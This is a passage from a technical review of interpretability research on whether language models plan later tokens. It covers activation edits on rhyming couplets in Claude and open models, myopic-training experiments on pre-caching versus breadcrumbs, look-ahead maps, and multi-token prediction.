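### Editing one direction in the state

To find out whether the model uses a word, researchers edit the hidden state and let the model continue:

1. Find the direction that the lens associates with the later word. For the J-lens, this is the word's J-lens vector. Another common choice is the difference between the average state in texts that lead to one word and in texts that lead to another.
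2. Remove that direction from the state, or replace it with the direction for a different word.
3. Let the model generate the rest of the text.
4. Repeat the test with an equally large change in an unrelated direction, and compare the results.

Replacement is usually more informative than removal. Almost any damage to the state can stop the model from writing "rabbit", but it will rarely make the model write "green" instead. Removal can also have no effect if other components supply the same information, as with attention heads.

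Hanna and Ameisen require two effects: one on the later word, which they call forward planning, and one on the words leading up to it, which they call backward planning.

Gurnee and colleagues replace one word with another by exchanging their amounts in the state. Let $V$ be a matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors for "fight" and "light". The edit is

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\text{swap}(c) - c\big)$$

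Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which gives the amounts $c$ of the two vectors that together come closest to the state. The rest of the state stays the same.

For example, if the vector for "fight" is $(1, 0, 0)$ and the vector for "light" is $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, the state $h = (3,\ 0.8,\ 5)$ contains 2.4 units of "fight" and 1 of "light". Exchanging these amounts gives $h' = (2.44,\ 1.92,\ 5)$, which is 1.25 away from $h$. A fair control would move the state by the same distance in some other direction.

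### What a transplant can show

Transplants like those in *Future Lens* can show that a state is able to make the model produce later tokens, but not that the model used the state this way in the original run. For example, the state at "in" might make an unrelated prompt continue with "New York City". The original run could still have produced "York" by attending to "New" and "Madison Square Garden" once "New" was part of the text.

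Replacing a state within the original text is a better test because the other sources of information are still there. If the model still follows the new state, that is some evidence, though not conclusive, that it normally takes the information from that position. Ma and Rui, who swapped states this way in rhyming couplets, acknowledge that the state at the line break might influence the rhyme only when someone inserts it artificially.

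### Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known evidence that a language model uses a later word comes from a poem. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of its line.

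To trace the computation, they used a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary model that imitates the feed-forward layers with 30 million units called features. Most features are inactive at any moment, and many have a recognizable meaning. At the line break, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". These made the model more likely to end the second line with "rabbit".

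Lindsey and colleagues then changed these features in the original model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. Both words rhyme with "grab it", so the activations at the line break must have encoded more than the required sound. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, because the "rabbit" features had been promoting the comparison that begins with "like". Without them, the model wrote a transition that suited "habit".

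They also tested whether the edit's position mattered by suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting a "green" feature from another poem at each token in turn. The edit affected the final word only at the line break, so it was not strong enough to force "green" from anywhere in the text.

Finally, they injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. If each word was tested once per poem, that is 35 of 50 trials, with a 95% interval of roughly 56% to 81%. The new lines often led naturally to the injected word, as in "Upon the meadow's verdant green." In one sample, injecting "rabbit" produced "a timid hare", so the edit seems to work partly through the word's meaning.

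Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed them or because the model doesn't always plan. They say their tracing gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are successes. The transcoder only approximates the model. The interventions also hold the lower layers at fixed values, so some agreement with the predicted mechanism is automatic. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's written output as the most important evidence.

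### Rhyme planning in open models

Claude's weights are not public, so other researchers have looked for the same behaviour in open models. They can usually change the rhyme the model writes by editing the state at the last word of the first line. But that edit changes the model's representation of the first line's rhyme, much as rewriting the word would. It could therefore change the rhyme even in a model that doesn't plan and only reads that word just before it needs a rhyme.

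Hanna and Ameisen found a mechanism of this kind in Qwen-3-14B. The model starts the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that mark the approaching ending cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound.

Edits at the line break are a stronger test. Ma and Rui used five pairs of prompts, with 20 generated samples each. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the state at the line break in the best layer changed the rhyme 63% of the time (95% interval 48% to 78%). The model followed the new state even though the original rhyme word was still in the text. The same edit at the rhyme word stopped working around layer 30, just as the edit at the line break began to work. These results suggest that from about layer 30 the model normally takes the rhyme from the line break.

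Much of this information reaches the line break through five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Ma and Rui recorded what these heads would output there if only the rhyme word's state changed, then inserted those outputs into the original run. The rhyme changed 57% of the time, while doing the same with randomly chosen sets of heads had no effect. Replacing the output of any one head alone had no measurable effect. A lens applied to each head in turn might therefore have identified the right heads, but ablating them one by one would not have confirmed their role.

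Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using average states instead of a state from one particular text. To change a rhyme with "sick" into one with "pain", they added

$$s = 1.5\,\big(\bar h_{\text{pain}} - \bar h_{\text{sick}}\big)$$

to the state at a single token. Here $\bar h_{\text{pain}}$ is the average state over lines that rhyme with "pain". This worked at the last word in every model, but the effect at the line break was pronounced only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The second of these agrees with what Ma and Rui found by a different method.

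In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues also found two attention heads that carry the rhyme into the second line. These heads attend to the rhyme word and the line break throughout the second line, but mostly affect the output near the end of that line. In four examples, replacing only their outputs reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect of the full edit.

#### Do the earlier words prepare for the rhyme?

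Maar and colleagues tested backward planning by deleting the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then asking the model to complete the rest. For instance, they gave it only "And stood for years, enduring every" and checked whether it still wrote a word that rhymes with "sick". All the models restored the intended rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under an edit led to the new rhyme about as often as unedited lines led to the original one.

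Hanna and Ameisen got a mostly negative result. In the larger Qwen-3 models, strengthening the features for a new rhyme sound at the end of the first line produced that rhyme about 40% of the time. But when they kept the edit in place and asked the model for only the final word, it was no more likely to produce the new rhyme after the line written for that rhyme than after the original line.

These results are compatible. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so even a weak hint in the second line could make a difference. In the other test, the edited first line still supplied the rhyme, which could hide a small contribution from the words in between. A line can also score above chance in the first test even if the model chooses its rhyme only a word or two before writing it. Hanna and Ameisen found features in some couplets that seemed to prepare short phrases, such as "in the night".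 When they activated these features in simple stories, larger models more often adapted the context to fit the planned word, though the result depended heavily on the strength of the edit.

#### Negative results in small models

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The features for "habit" mattered only at the final step and did not affect the words before it, so the paper concludes that this model improvised.

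*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) at first appeared to replicate the Claude result in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one example, suppressing "-out" rhymes and injecting "around" raised the probability of "around" from about 0.00000005 to 0.457, but only when the edit was at the prompt's final token. The prompt stopped just before the rhyme word, so "around" was the next token (offset 0). The experiment therefore shows that the edit can change the next token, but not that the model uses a later one. According to a July 2026 correction, the same edit has no effect at the line break in either model.

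Jacopin also tried to change the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B in six other ways, including with differences between average states, but none worked. Maar and colleagues changed rhymes with such differences in all their models, so an edit may fail because of the chosen prompt or position rather than because of what the model represents.

| Models | Effect of an edit on the final rhyme | Do earlier words lead to the new rhyme? | Source |
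|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70% success at the line break | Yes, in the published examples | Lindsey and colleagues |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% success at the line break | Not measured | Ma and Rui |
| 13 other models, 0.6 to 70 billion parameters | 0–7% success at the line break, even when editing all layers at once | Not measured | Ma and Rui |
| 23 models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Works at the rhyme word; pronounced at the line break in only two model sizes | Yes, above chance | Maar and colleagues |
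| Qwen-3, up to 14 billion parameters | About 40% success in the larger models | No clear effect over the whole line | Hanna and Ameisen |
| Gemma-2-2B | Only just before the rhyme | No | *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* |
| Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B | None at the line break | Not measured | Jacopin |

Gemma 2 9B uses the line break, while the larger Llama-3.1-70B does not appear to, so size alone does not explain which models use it. Maar and colleagues say that planning exists in models with as few as 1 billion parameters, though more weakly, while Hanna and Ameisen say that it emerges with scale. Much of this disagreement comes from what each team counts as planning.

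### Planning for articles and code

The choice between "a" and "an" tests for planning over a much shorter distance. When Qwen-3 completes "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" are active before it writes "an". Hanna and Ameisen set such features to zero in cases the model had answered correctly, which made "an" less likely. In cases it had got wrong, they multiplied the features by five, which made "an" more likely, while strengthening random features didn't help. Both changes had almost no effect on cases that called for "a".

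The "accountant" features might have promoted "an" directly, without reasoning back from the later word. To check this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the edits while freezing the model's other features, which left only the direct effect. The edits then had a much weaker effect and no longer reliably helped. Most of the original effect therefore passed through other features, including ones that promote "a" or "an". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had similar features, but only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" reliably.

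Maar and colleagues found the same pattern in question answering. They edited the state at the end of a question to favour a different answer, such as "heart" instead of "eye". The models then changed the article as well as the noun.

The code examples in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* are less convincing. In one, Gemma-2-2B writes code to sort a list by each item's second element, which requires the index "1" later in the line. Suppressing a feature associated with "1" made the model close the bracket early instead of writing the comma before the sorting rule. This fits the paper's definition of planning, but the feature might represent the instruction to use the second element rather than a prediction of the token "1".

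The paper also traces a plan for the "2" in the formula for tetrahedral numbers back to the word "find" in the prompt. The task is to find the $n$-th tetrahedral number, so "find" probably comes before "tetrahedral". If it does, the state at "find" can't contain a plan for that formula, because the model hasn't yet read what it must calculate. Suppressing the feature still made the later "2" disappear, so an edit can meet the causal criteria even when the state doesn't forecast the later token.

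### Swapping J-lens directions in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues' main tests concern the J-space, the set of states formed by adding a few J-lens vectors with positive weights. In one test, they asked Claude to think of a sport silently and then name it. The J-lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby" at all positions, the model answered "Rugby".

They repeated this across 14 categories, using replacements that were not among the model's ten most likely answers. J-lens vectors moved the replacement into the top five in 88% of trials. To test whether other representations of the same concepts worked equally well, they built a separate vector for each concept from the model's average state just before it responded to a request to talk about that concept. They split each vector into the part inside the J-space and the remainder.

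| Vectors used for the swap | Replacement reaches the top five |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| Part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

The part inside the J-space contained only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance, but the team scaled the edits to the same size. They also tested whether the remainder had its effect because later layers wrote the concept back into the J-space. When they held the relevant J-space values fixed, the 5% fell to zero.

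These results show that the J-space matters when the model reports its choice. They are weaker evidence about reading ahead, because the measured answer is the next token. The poetry example is more relevant. After "The soldier marched into the night," the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens had shown "fight" at the start of that line. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light". As with "rabbit" and "habit", both words fit the rhyme, and the word before the rhyme changed too. But this is a single example, and the other word that changed was right next to the rhyme.

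### Objections to the evidence from edits

Gurnee and colleagues chose J-lens vectors for their average effect on the model's output, so we would expect editing them to change the output. A vector chosen this way could affect the answer when someone adds it, even if the model normally ignores it. Anthropic's summary therefore goes too far in arguing that editing the J-space would have done nothing if it were only a scoreboard. For the same reason, the 88% success rate is weak evidence that the model normally uses these vectors. The gap between 59% and 5% has a similar problem, because the team also used J-lens vectors to split each concept vector.

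An edit is better evidence that the model uses a token if it changes words other than the edited one. When the model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, replacing the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. The vector for "ant" should promote the word "ant", not "6", so the model must have used the new animal to find the new number. Across 50 similar questions, swaps produced the corresponding new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

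The "ant" vector might still contain some of the answer "6". To check, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer. The intermediate swap took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier than the answer swap, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then recalls how many legs it has. This check does not cover the couplet, where the "light" vector might have promoted "morning" directly. Freezing the other features, as Hanna and Ameisen did for "an", would test this.

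Edits can also push a state outside its normal range, where the model's response is weak evidence of how it handles ordinary text. Hanna and Ameisen, for example, multiplied the old rhyme features by −3 and the new ones by 7. In another J-lens test, Gurnee and colleagues edited the model's state to swap concepts such as countries and months in questions about them. The answer changed as predicted in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the edit. The extra successes show that the model can use a stronger signal, but they don't necessarily show how it uses the signal it normally produces.

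Ma and Rui's swaps partly avoid this problem because the new state comes from a real run on similar text. Their controls used states from an unrelated sentence, or all zeros, in place of the rhyme word's state. Neither control produced the target rhyme more than occasionally, so disruption alone doesn't explain their results. But even a state from a real run can be unusual in its new context, where the first line still ends with a different rhyme. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* therefore does not count an edit as evidence of planning if the model produces nonsense afterward.

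| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| An equally large change in another direction | Any disturbance of that size would have the same effect |
| A state from unrelated text | Replacing the state disrupts the model in a way that happens to change the word |
| The same edit at other positions | The edit forces the word regardless of position |
| Another word with the same rhyme | The state contains only the required sound |
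| Freezing the model's other features | The edited direction promotes the earlier word directly |
| Finishing the second line without the first | The edit changed only the final word |

None of these controls shows that planning is common. Rhyme encourages planning because the poet knows roughly where the rhyming word will come and has several words to prepare for it. The tests with articles show that models also use later words outside poetry, but mostly over very short distances. Ma and Rui suggest looking next at prose, code and multi-step reasoning. Hanna and Ameisen expect models to learn planning separately for each task, starting with common tasks where it most reduces their prediction errors. Success with couplets may therefore not carry over to other kinds of text.

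## Testing whether the information was computed for later use

Editing a hidden state can show that a model uses its representation of a later word, but not why the model learned to represent that word so early. The breadcrumbs and pre-caching hypotheses explain this differently and predict different results when researchers change how a model learns.

According to the breadcrumbs hypothesis, a model doesn't need training that rewards preparing for later tokens, because text is coherent. To predict "New" after "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model has to represent New York City in some way, and that representation is also the best available basis for predicting "York" and "City". Topic, tone and grammar also help with both the next token and later ones. If the hypothesis is right, a model that learns only from next-token errors at each position should predict almost as well as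 an ordinary model, and later tokens should be about as easy to decode from its states.

A transformer does the same amount of computation for every token. An easy token leaves capacity unused, while a hard one, such as a word that must both rhyme and make sense, may need more steps than one pass allows. A model can spread this work over several positions by starting early, and the pre-caching hypothesis is that models do this. If they do, removing the incentive to prepare should make their predictions worse, especially late in a text, where there are more earlier positions to draw on. A model that no longer has to prepare should also get slightly better at the current token.

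### How myopic training removes the incentive

To test these predictions, Wu and colleagues separated the effects of each error during training. Imagine that the model has its own copy of the weights, $\theta_i$, at each position $i$. The loss at position $j$, written $\ell_j$, depends on the copies at $j$ and at all earlier positions, because attention reads the earlier states. Since the copies are really the same weights $\theta$, the full gradient is a sum:

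$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve the prediction at the position itself. The terms with $j > i$ change the computation at one position to reduce an error at a later one, so an error on "City" can change how the model processes "in". Myopic training drops the $j > i$ terms. Attention still reads the earlier states, but training treats them as fixed inputs, so errors at later positions can train the model to use those states better but not to compute them differently.

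The myopia gap is the myopic model's loss minus the ordinary model's. A small gap is ambiguous because preparing for later tokens can raise the loss at the current token while lowering it later. If preparation raises the loss by 0.30 at the current token and lowers it by 0.35 later, the gap is only 0.05, even though the model prepares a great deal. Wu and colleagues therefore also estimated the increase at the current token separately. They trained another model to predict the next token while reading the ordinary model's frozen states at earlier positions. Later positions don't use this model's states, so any improvement over the ordinary model shows how much preparation raised the ordinary model's loss at the current token.

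### A task that rewards preparation

Wu and colleagues first checked that transformers can learn to pre-cache at all. Their artificial task uses a sequence of random numbers $x_n$, each with a switch $z_n$ that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The model has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1-z_n)\,x_n$$

When the switch is off, the answer is the current number. When it is on, the answer is the sum of ten sines, one for each of the previous ten numbers. Computing $\sin(10x_n)$ at position $n$ never helps with the answer there, but it means the model only has to add up existing values at later positions. A two-layer model that doesn't compute the sines in advance has to compute all ten in one layer.

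Ordinary training produced the early solution. With the switch always on, the ordinary model's loss was 0.0074, while the myopic model's was 1.26, the same as it would get by always answering zero. With $p = 0.01$, there is about a 90% chance that no later position will need a given sine. The ordinary model's loss was still far lower, at 0.096 against 1.10 (both divided by $p$). A linear probe could read $\sin(10x_n)$ from the state at position $n$ after the first layer. The probe could not have computed the sine itself, because $x_n$ and $\sin(10x_n)$ have almost no linear relationship.

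Next-token training can therefore produce pre-caching, even of information that the model will probably never need. But the stored sine is an intermediate result rather than a prediction of a later output, and the task doesn't show how often pre-caching is useful for predicting ordinary language.

### The myopia gap in GPT-2 and Pythia

For ordinary language, Wu and colleagues trained models with GPT-2's 124-million-parameter architecture from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens.

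| Model | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Next token only, reading the ordinary model's earlier states | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12, so the myopic model gave the correct token about 11% less probability on average. Access to earlier tokens lowered the ordinary model's loss by 2.05, and the myopic model kept 94% of that improvement. Preparation raised the loss by an estimated 0.02 only, which could be noise because the paper reports one value per model. Wu and colleagues conclude that models of this size mostly leave breadcrumbs. The myopic model did better at the start of a text, where it could devote all its computation to the next token, and fell behind as the preceding text got longer, which also fits a small amount of pre-caching.

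Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters upward, and they describe pre-caching as no longer negligible at 2.8 billion. They show these results only in charts.

The trend is weaker evidence than the GPT-2 result because the Pythia models had already gone through ordinary training before the team trained them further, either normally or myopically, on 10 million passages of 64 tokens. The myopic versions could have kept some pre-cached features from that earlier training, which would make the gap too small. Larger models were also trained with smaller batches, so the 2.8-billion-parameter model received eight times as many weight updates as the 70-million-parameter one. The extra updates gave its two versions more opportunity to diverge, which could make the gap grow with model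 size for reasons unrelated to planning.

These comparisons measure next-token loss, not how well a lens can decode later tokens. To test the other breadcrumbs prediction, researchers could train the same kind of future-token lens on an ordinary model and a myopic one. If the lenses worked equally well, preparation for later tokens could not explain why those tokens are decodable.

### Tracing the training signal behind a feature

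*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* asks the same question about individual features, meaning directions in the hidden state. For a state at one layer and position, it splits the training gradient into three parts:

- the direct part, which comes from the next-token error at that position
- the pre-cached part, which comes from errors at later positions and reaches the state through attention
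- the shared part, which doesn't pass through that state at all

The shared part matters because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. Suppose the weights learn to recall "basketball" at "Jordan" from texts in which "basketball" is the next token. They will also recall it at "Jordan" in "Jordan plays the sport of", where "basketball" is at offset 4. A lens could then read "basketball" at "Jordan" even though it doesn't help predict the next token and the model never learned to store it for later.

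The breadcrumbs hypothesis claims that the features most useful for predicting the next token are also the most useful later. A small myopia gap doesn't show this, because myopic training does not remove the shared part. Some features that are useful later may help predict the next token only in other texts or at other positions.

The researchers estimate how much each part of the gradient contributed to a feature by training a model, finding the feature in the finished version, and then repeating the training run exactly. At every step of the repeat, they calculate how far each part moves the feature toward its final form. They tried this on a small transformer trained on random games of Othello. Some squares on the board have no effect on which moves are legal next, but the model represents them anyway. For these squares, the direct contribution was indistinguishable from zero (95% interval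 −4.7 to 2.7). The pre-cached contribution was positive (0.6 to 3.1), but the shared one was probably larger (2.9 to 9.9). These results come from a single training run.

Small language models trained on children's stories had a much larger myopia gap than GPT-2. Over ten runs, the average loss was 3.29 for myopic models and 2.53 for ordinary ones, a gap of 0.76. These models have only four layers and hidden states of 128 numbers, so preparing information for later tokens cannot simply become more important as models get larger. The losses are not directly comparable with GPT-2's because the text, tokenizer and length of training differ.

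Repetition may explain part of the gap. When a name such as "Lily Brown" recurs in a story, a model can predict "Brown" by finding the earlier "Lily" and copying what followed it. In the usual mechanism, an attention head in an early layer first marks each token with the one before it. A later head can then find a token marked "Lily". The mark on the first "Brown" does little to help predict the word after it, so myopic training does little to encourage it. In an artificial task that requires this mechanism, ordinary models were right at least 99% of the time, while myopic models reached only 76%.

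A pre-cached feature can thus describe earlier text. The myopia gap includes every kind of preparation, so a large gap is not evidence that hidden states contain forecasts of later words. In the story models, probes for simple grammatical features did about equally well with and without pre-caching, but pre-caching mattered more for a feature that tracks a token's position in the story.

### Look-ahead maps on Gemma 2

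Repeating the training of a large model is too expensive, so for Gemma 2 2B the researchers estimated the two contributions from the finished model. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks each hidden state into features. They removed one feature at position $i$ and measured how much the model's predictions changed at the next token and over the tokens that followed:

$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

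Here $d_j$ is the KL divergence between the predictions for token $j$ with and without the feature. A high $Q$ means the feature mainly affects later predictions, which the researchers take as a sign of pre-caching. Across 14,565 features, $Q$ ranged from 0.002 to about 13,700. Features at both extremes were often related to code or the formal structure of text.

They then trained linear look-ahead maps, which are closely related to the state map in *Future Lens*. They found the hidden-state directions that each map relies on most and measured how closely each feature aligned with them. The correlation between $Q$ and alignment was negative for every map, up to five tokens ahead, so the maps relied more on features that mainly affect the next token. If models store features for later and those features make later tokens decodable, high-$Q$ features should have aligned best.

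The researchers call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It does suggest that linear future-token lenses mostly read information that serves the next prediction. But it is weaker evidence about whether the model prepares for later tokens:

- $Q$ is a ratio. A feature that changes the next prediction by 0.5 and later ones by 0.5 has a $Q$ of 1. Another that changes them by 0.01 and 0.1 has a $Q$ of 10, though its effect on later predictions is only a fifth as large.
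- A linear map that predicts later tokens will naturally use whatever determines the next-token distribution, since that distribution already implies much about what follows. A map trained only on what the distribution leaves unexplained might use different features.
- A pre-cached feature may need more processing before it points to a particular token. A record of an unclosed bracket affects later code, but a linear map can't tell from it where the bracket will close.
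- The maps learn from general text. If planning occurs mostly in special cases such as rhymes, it would barely affect the directions on which the maps rely most.

The researchers also acknowledge that $Q$ describes only the region around the finished model, not the whole course of training. A feature could have developed because later positions needed it and then become useful for the next token too.

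### How the planning horizon depends on the task

*Internal Planning in Language Models* measures how far ahead a model's computation is related to its output, using models with the GPT-3 Small architecture. For each prompt, one autoencoder compresses the hidden states from all positions and all layers except the last into a single code from a fixed set. Another does the same for the last-layer state behind each token the model then writes. The researchers count how often pairs of codes occur together to calculate their mutual information, which is how much one code reveals about the other. They divide each value by the highest in the same experiment, so the results show how the relationship changes with distance but not its absolute strength.

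On an artificial grammar, the relationship was strongest at offset 0 and fell to about a fifth of that level by offset 10. A larger model with 0.3 billion parameters showed the same rapid decline. In a path-finding task, the prompt lists the connections in a network and the model writes a route from start to goal. On this task, the relationship stayed strong along the route. On the shorter routes, the prompt's code was more informative about the second intermediate stop than the first. The researchers suggest that the model works backward from the goal, as a person might.

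They also tested whether models represent routes they don't take. Each network had two correct routes and a decoy. When a model had written one correct route, the prompt's code shared 7.6 times as much information with the other correct route as with the decoy on short problems and 1.45 times as much on long ones.

The researchers use mutual information only for comparisons, not as a direct measure of planning. A difference between tasks may also come from the tasks themselves. A grammar allows many continuations, so a token ten places later is hard to predict from the prompt, but in the path-finding task the prompt nearly determines the whole route. A code that only summarized the prompt would therefore show a short horizon on the grammar and a long one on the routes, without any planning. The method also doesn't distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, because it is applied to finished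 computations and doesn't show why the model learned them.

Artificial tasks are good evidence that transformers can learn to compute information for later use, but poor evidence of how often language models do so. A model trained on a single task can devote its whole capacity to it, and the designers can make preparation essential. In ordinary text, a model can predict most words without starting a long calculation several tokens earlier. Code, arithmetic and verse are more like the artificial tasks, so the results may apply better to them.

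### Models trained to predict several tokens

Ordinary training can fail to produce planning even when the task requires it. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested models on graphs where two paths leave a start node and only one reaches the goal. Choosing the first step is hard, but every later step follows the only available connection. Models trained only to predict the next token stayed at 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, however much data they received. Models that also had to predict the token at offset 1 reached 100% with 500,000 examples. Both kinds of model wrote one token at a time during the test.

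The failure arises because training supplies the true preceding tokens. Once the correct first step is in the input, the rest of the path is easy to predict, so later errors are small and do little to train the model to prepare for those steps. Similarly, "York" is easy to predict once "New" is in the input, and the remaining error does almost nothing to train the model to represent "York" at "in". Fixed phrases are therefore poor candidates for pre-caching, even though they are among the easiest cases for a future-token lens.

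Huang and colleagues use a simplified two-layer version to show how the extra target helps. An additional output reads the first layer and has to predict the goal, so that layer learns to attend to the goal. The second layer can then find the node connected to the goal. Under next-token training, both layers have to become useful together, which makes this solution much harder to find. Huang and colleagues saw the same attention pattern in a standard eight-layer transformer.

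Supplying true tokens does not fully explain the advantage. In a harder task with a choice at every step, next-token training improved with more data, but multi-token training was still better in most settings. The benefit also varied greatly between tasks. Predicting seven tokens instead of one raised accuracy from 10% to 87% on logic puzzles, but only from 60% to 65% on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. *Internal Planning in Language Models* found no consistent difference between the two kinds of training in how far ahead the codes were related.

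Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026), in *LightMTP*, made the comparison on general text, with models of 1.4 to 1.5 billion parameters. Their method trains a small extra module to predict the model's own middle-layer states several positions ahead, then discards the module. They also trained models with existing multi-token methods. Linear probes generally recovered later tokens better from all these models than from ordinary ones, but usually at some cost to next-token prediction. Czinczoll and colleagues call the ratio the anticipation cost:

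$$\text{anticipation cost} = \frac{\text{increase in next-token loss}}{\text{gain in accuracy on later tokens}}$$

The effect on next-token performance depended heavily on the method. One version of LightMTP matched the ordinary model, while a method modelled on DeepSeek's did clearly worse. On Countdown, the ordinary model solved 46% of new problems and the best LightMTP version solved 57%. So breadcrumbs do not supply everything that would help, and ordinary training leaves out some information about later tokens that a model of this size could hold with almost no loss in next-token performance.

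But the probes read the last layer, so the information they found can affect later text only through the next token. That information is there because the extra module needed it in training. The better Countdown results suggest that training also changed lower layers, but the probes did not test this.

### When decodability, use and purpose differ

| Information in the state | Can a lens read a later token? | Does the model use it? | Did the model learn it for later positions? |
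|---|---|---|---|
| A forecast of "New", which implies "York" | Yes | Yes, to write "New" | No need to assume so |
| A mark recording the previous token | No | Yes | Largely |
| "accountant", before the model writes "an" | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily, since it helps predict "an" |
| The coming rhyme at the line break in Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | Edits have almost no effect | Unknown |
| "rabbit" at the line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes | Yes | Untested |
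| Later tokens in the last layer after multi-token training | Yes | Only through the next token | No, for the extra training module |

The "accountant" case shows that planning differs from pre-caching. Hanna and Ameisen count a representation as planning only if it also shapes the words that lead up to the planned one. Such a representation improves the model's predictions of those earlier words, so even myopic training would reward it. A model could therefore meet their definition without any pre-caching. A model can also pre-cache without planning, for example by marking each token with the one before it.

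Rhymes are a better place to look for both. Representing "rabbit" at the line break probably does little to help the model predict the first word of the next line, so next-token errors at that position do little to train the representation. But the shared part of the gradient could still produce it, because the same weights are also used to predict rhyme words at the ends of lines.

Researchers could test for pre-caching in rhymes by training two otherwise identical models, one normally and one myopically, and repeating the edit at the line break in both. If the edit worked only in the normally trained model, pre-caching would be the likely explanation. The experiment would take a lot of compute. The largest model that Wu and colleagues trained myopically has 2.8 billion parameters, and they did not train it from scratch. The smallest open model in which Maar and colleagues found a pronounced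 effect at the line break has 9 billion.
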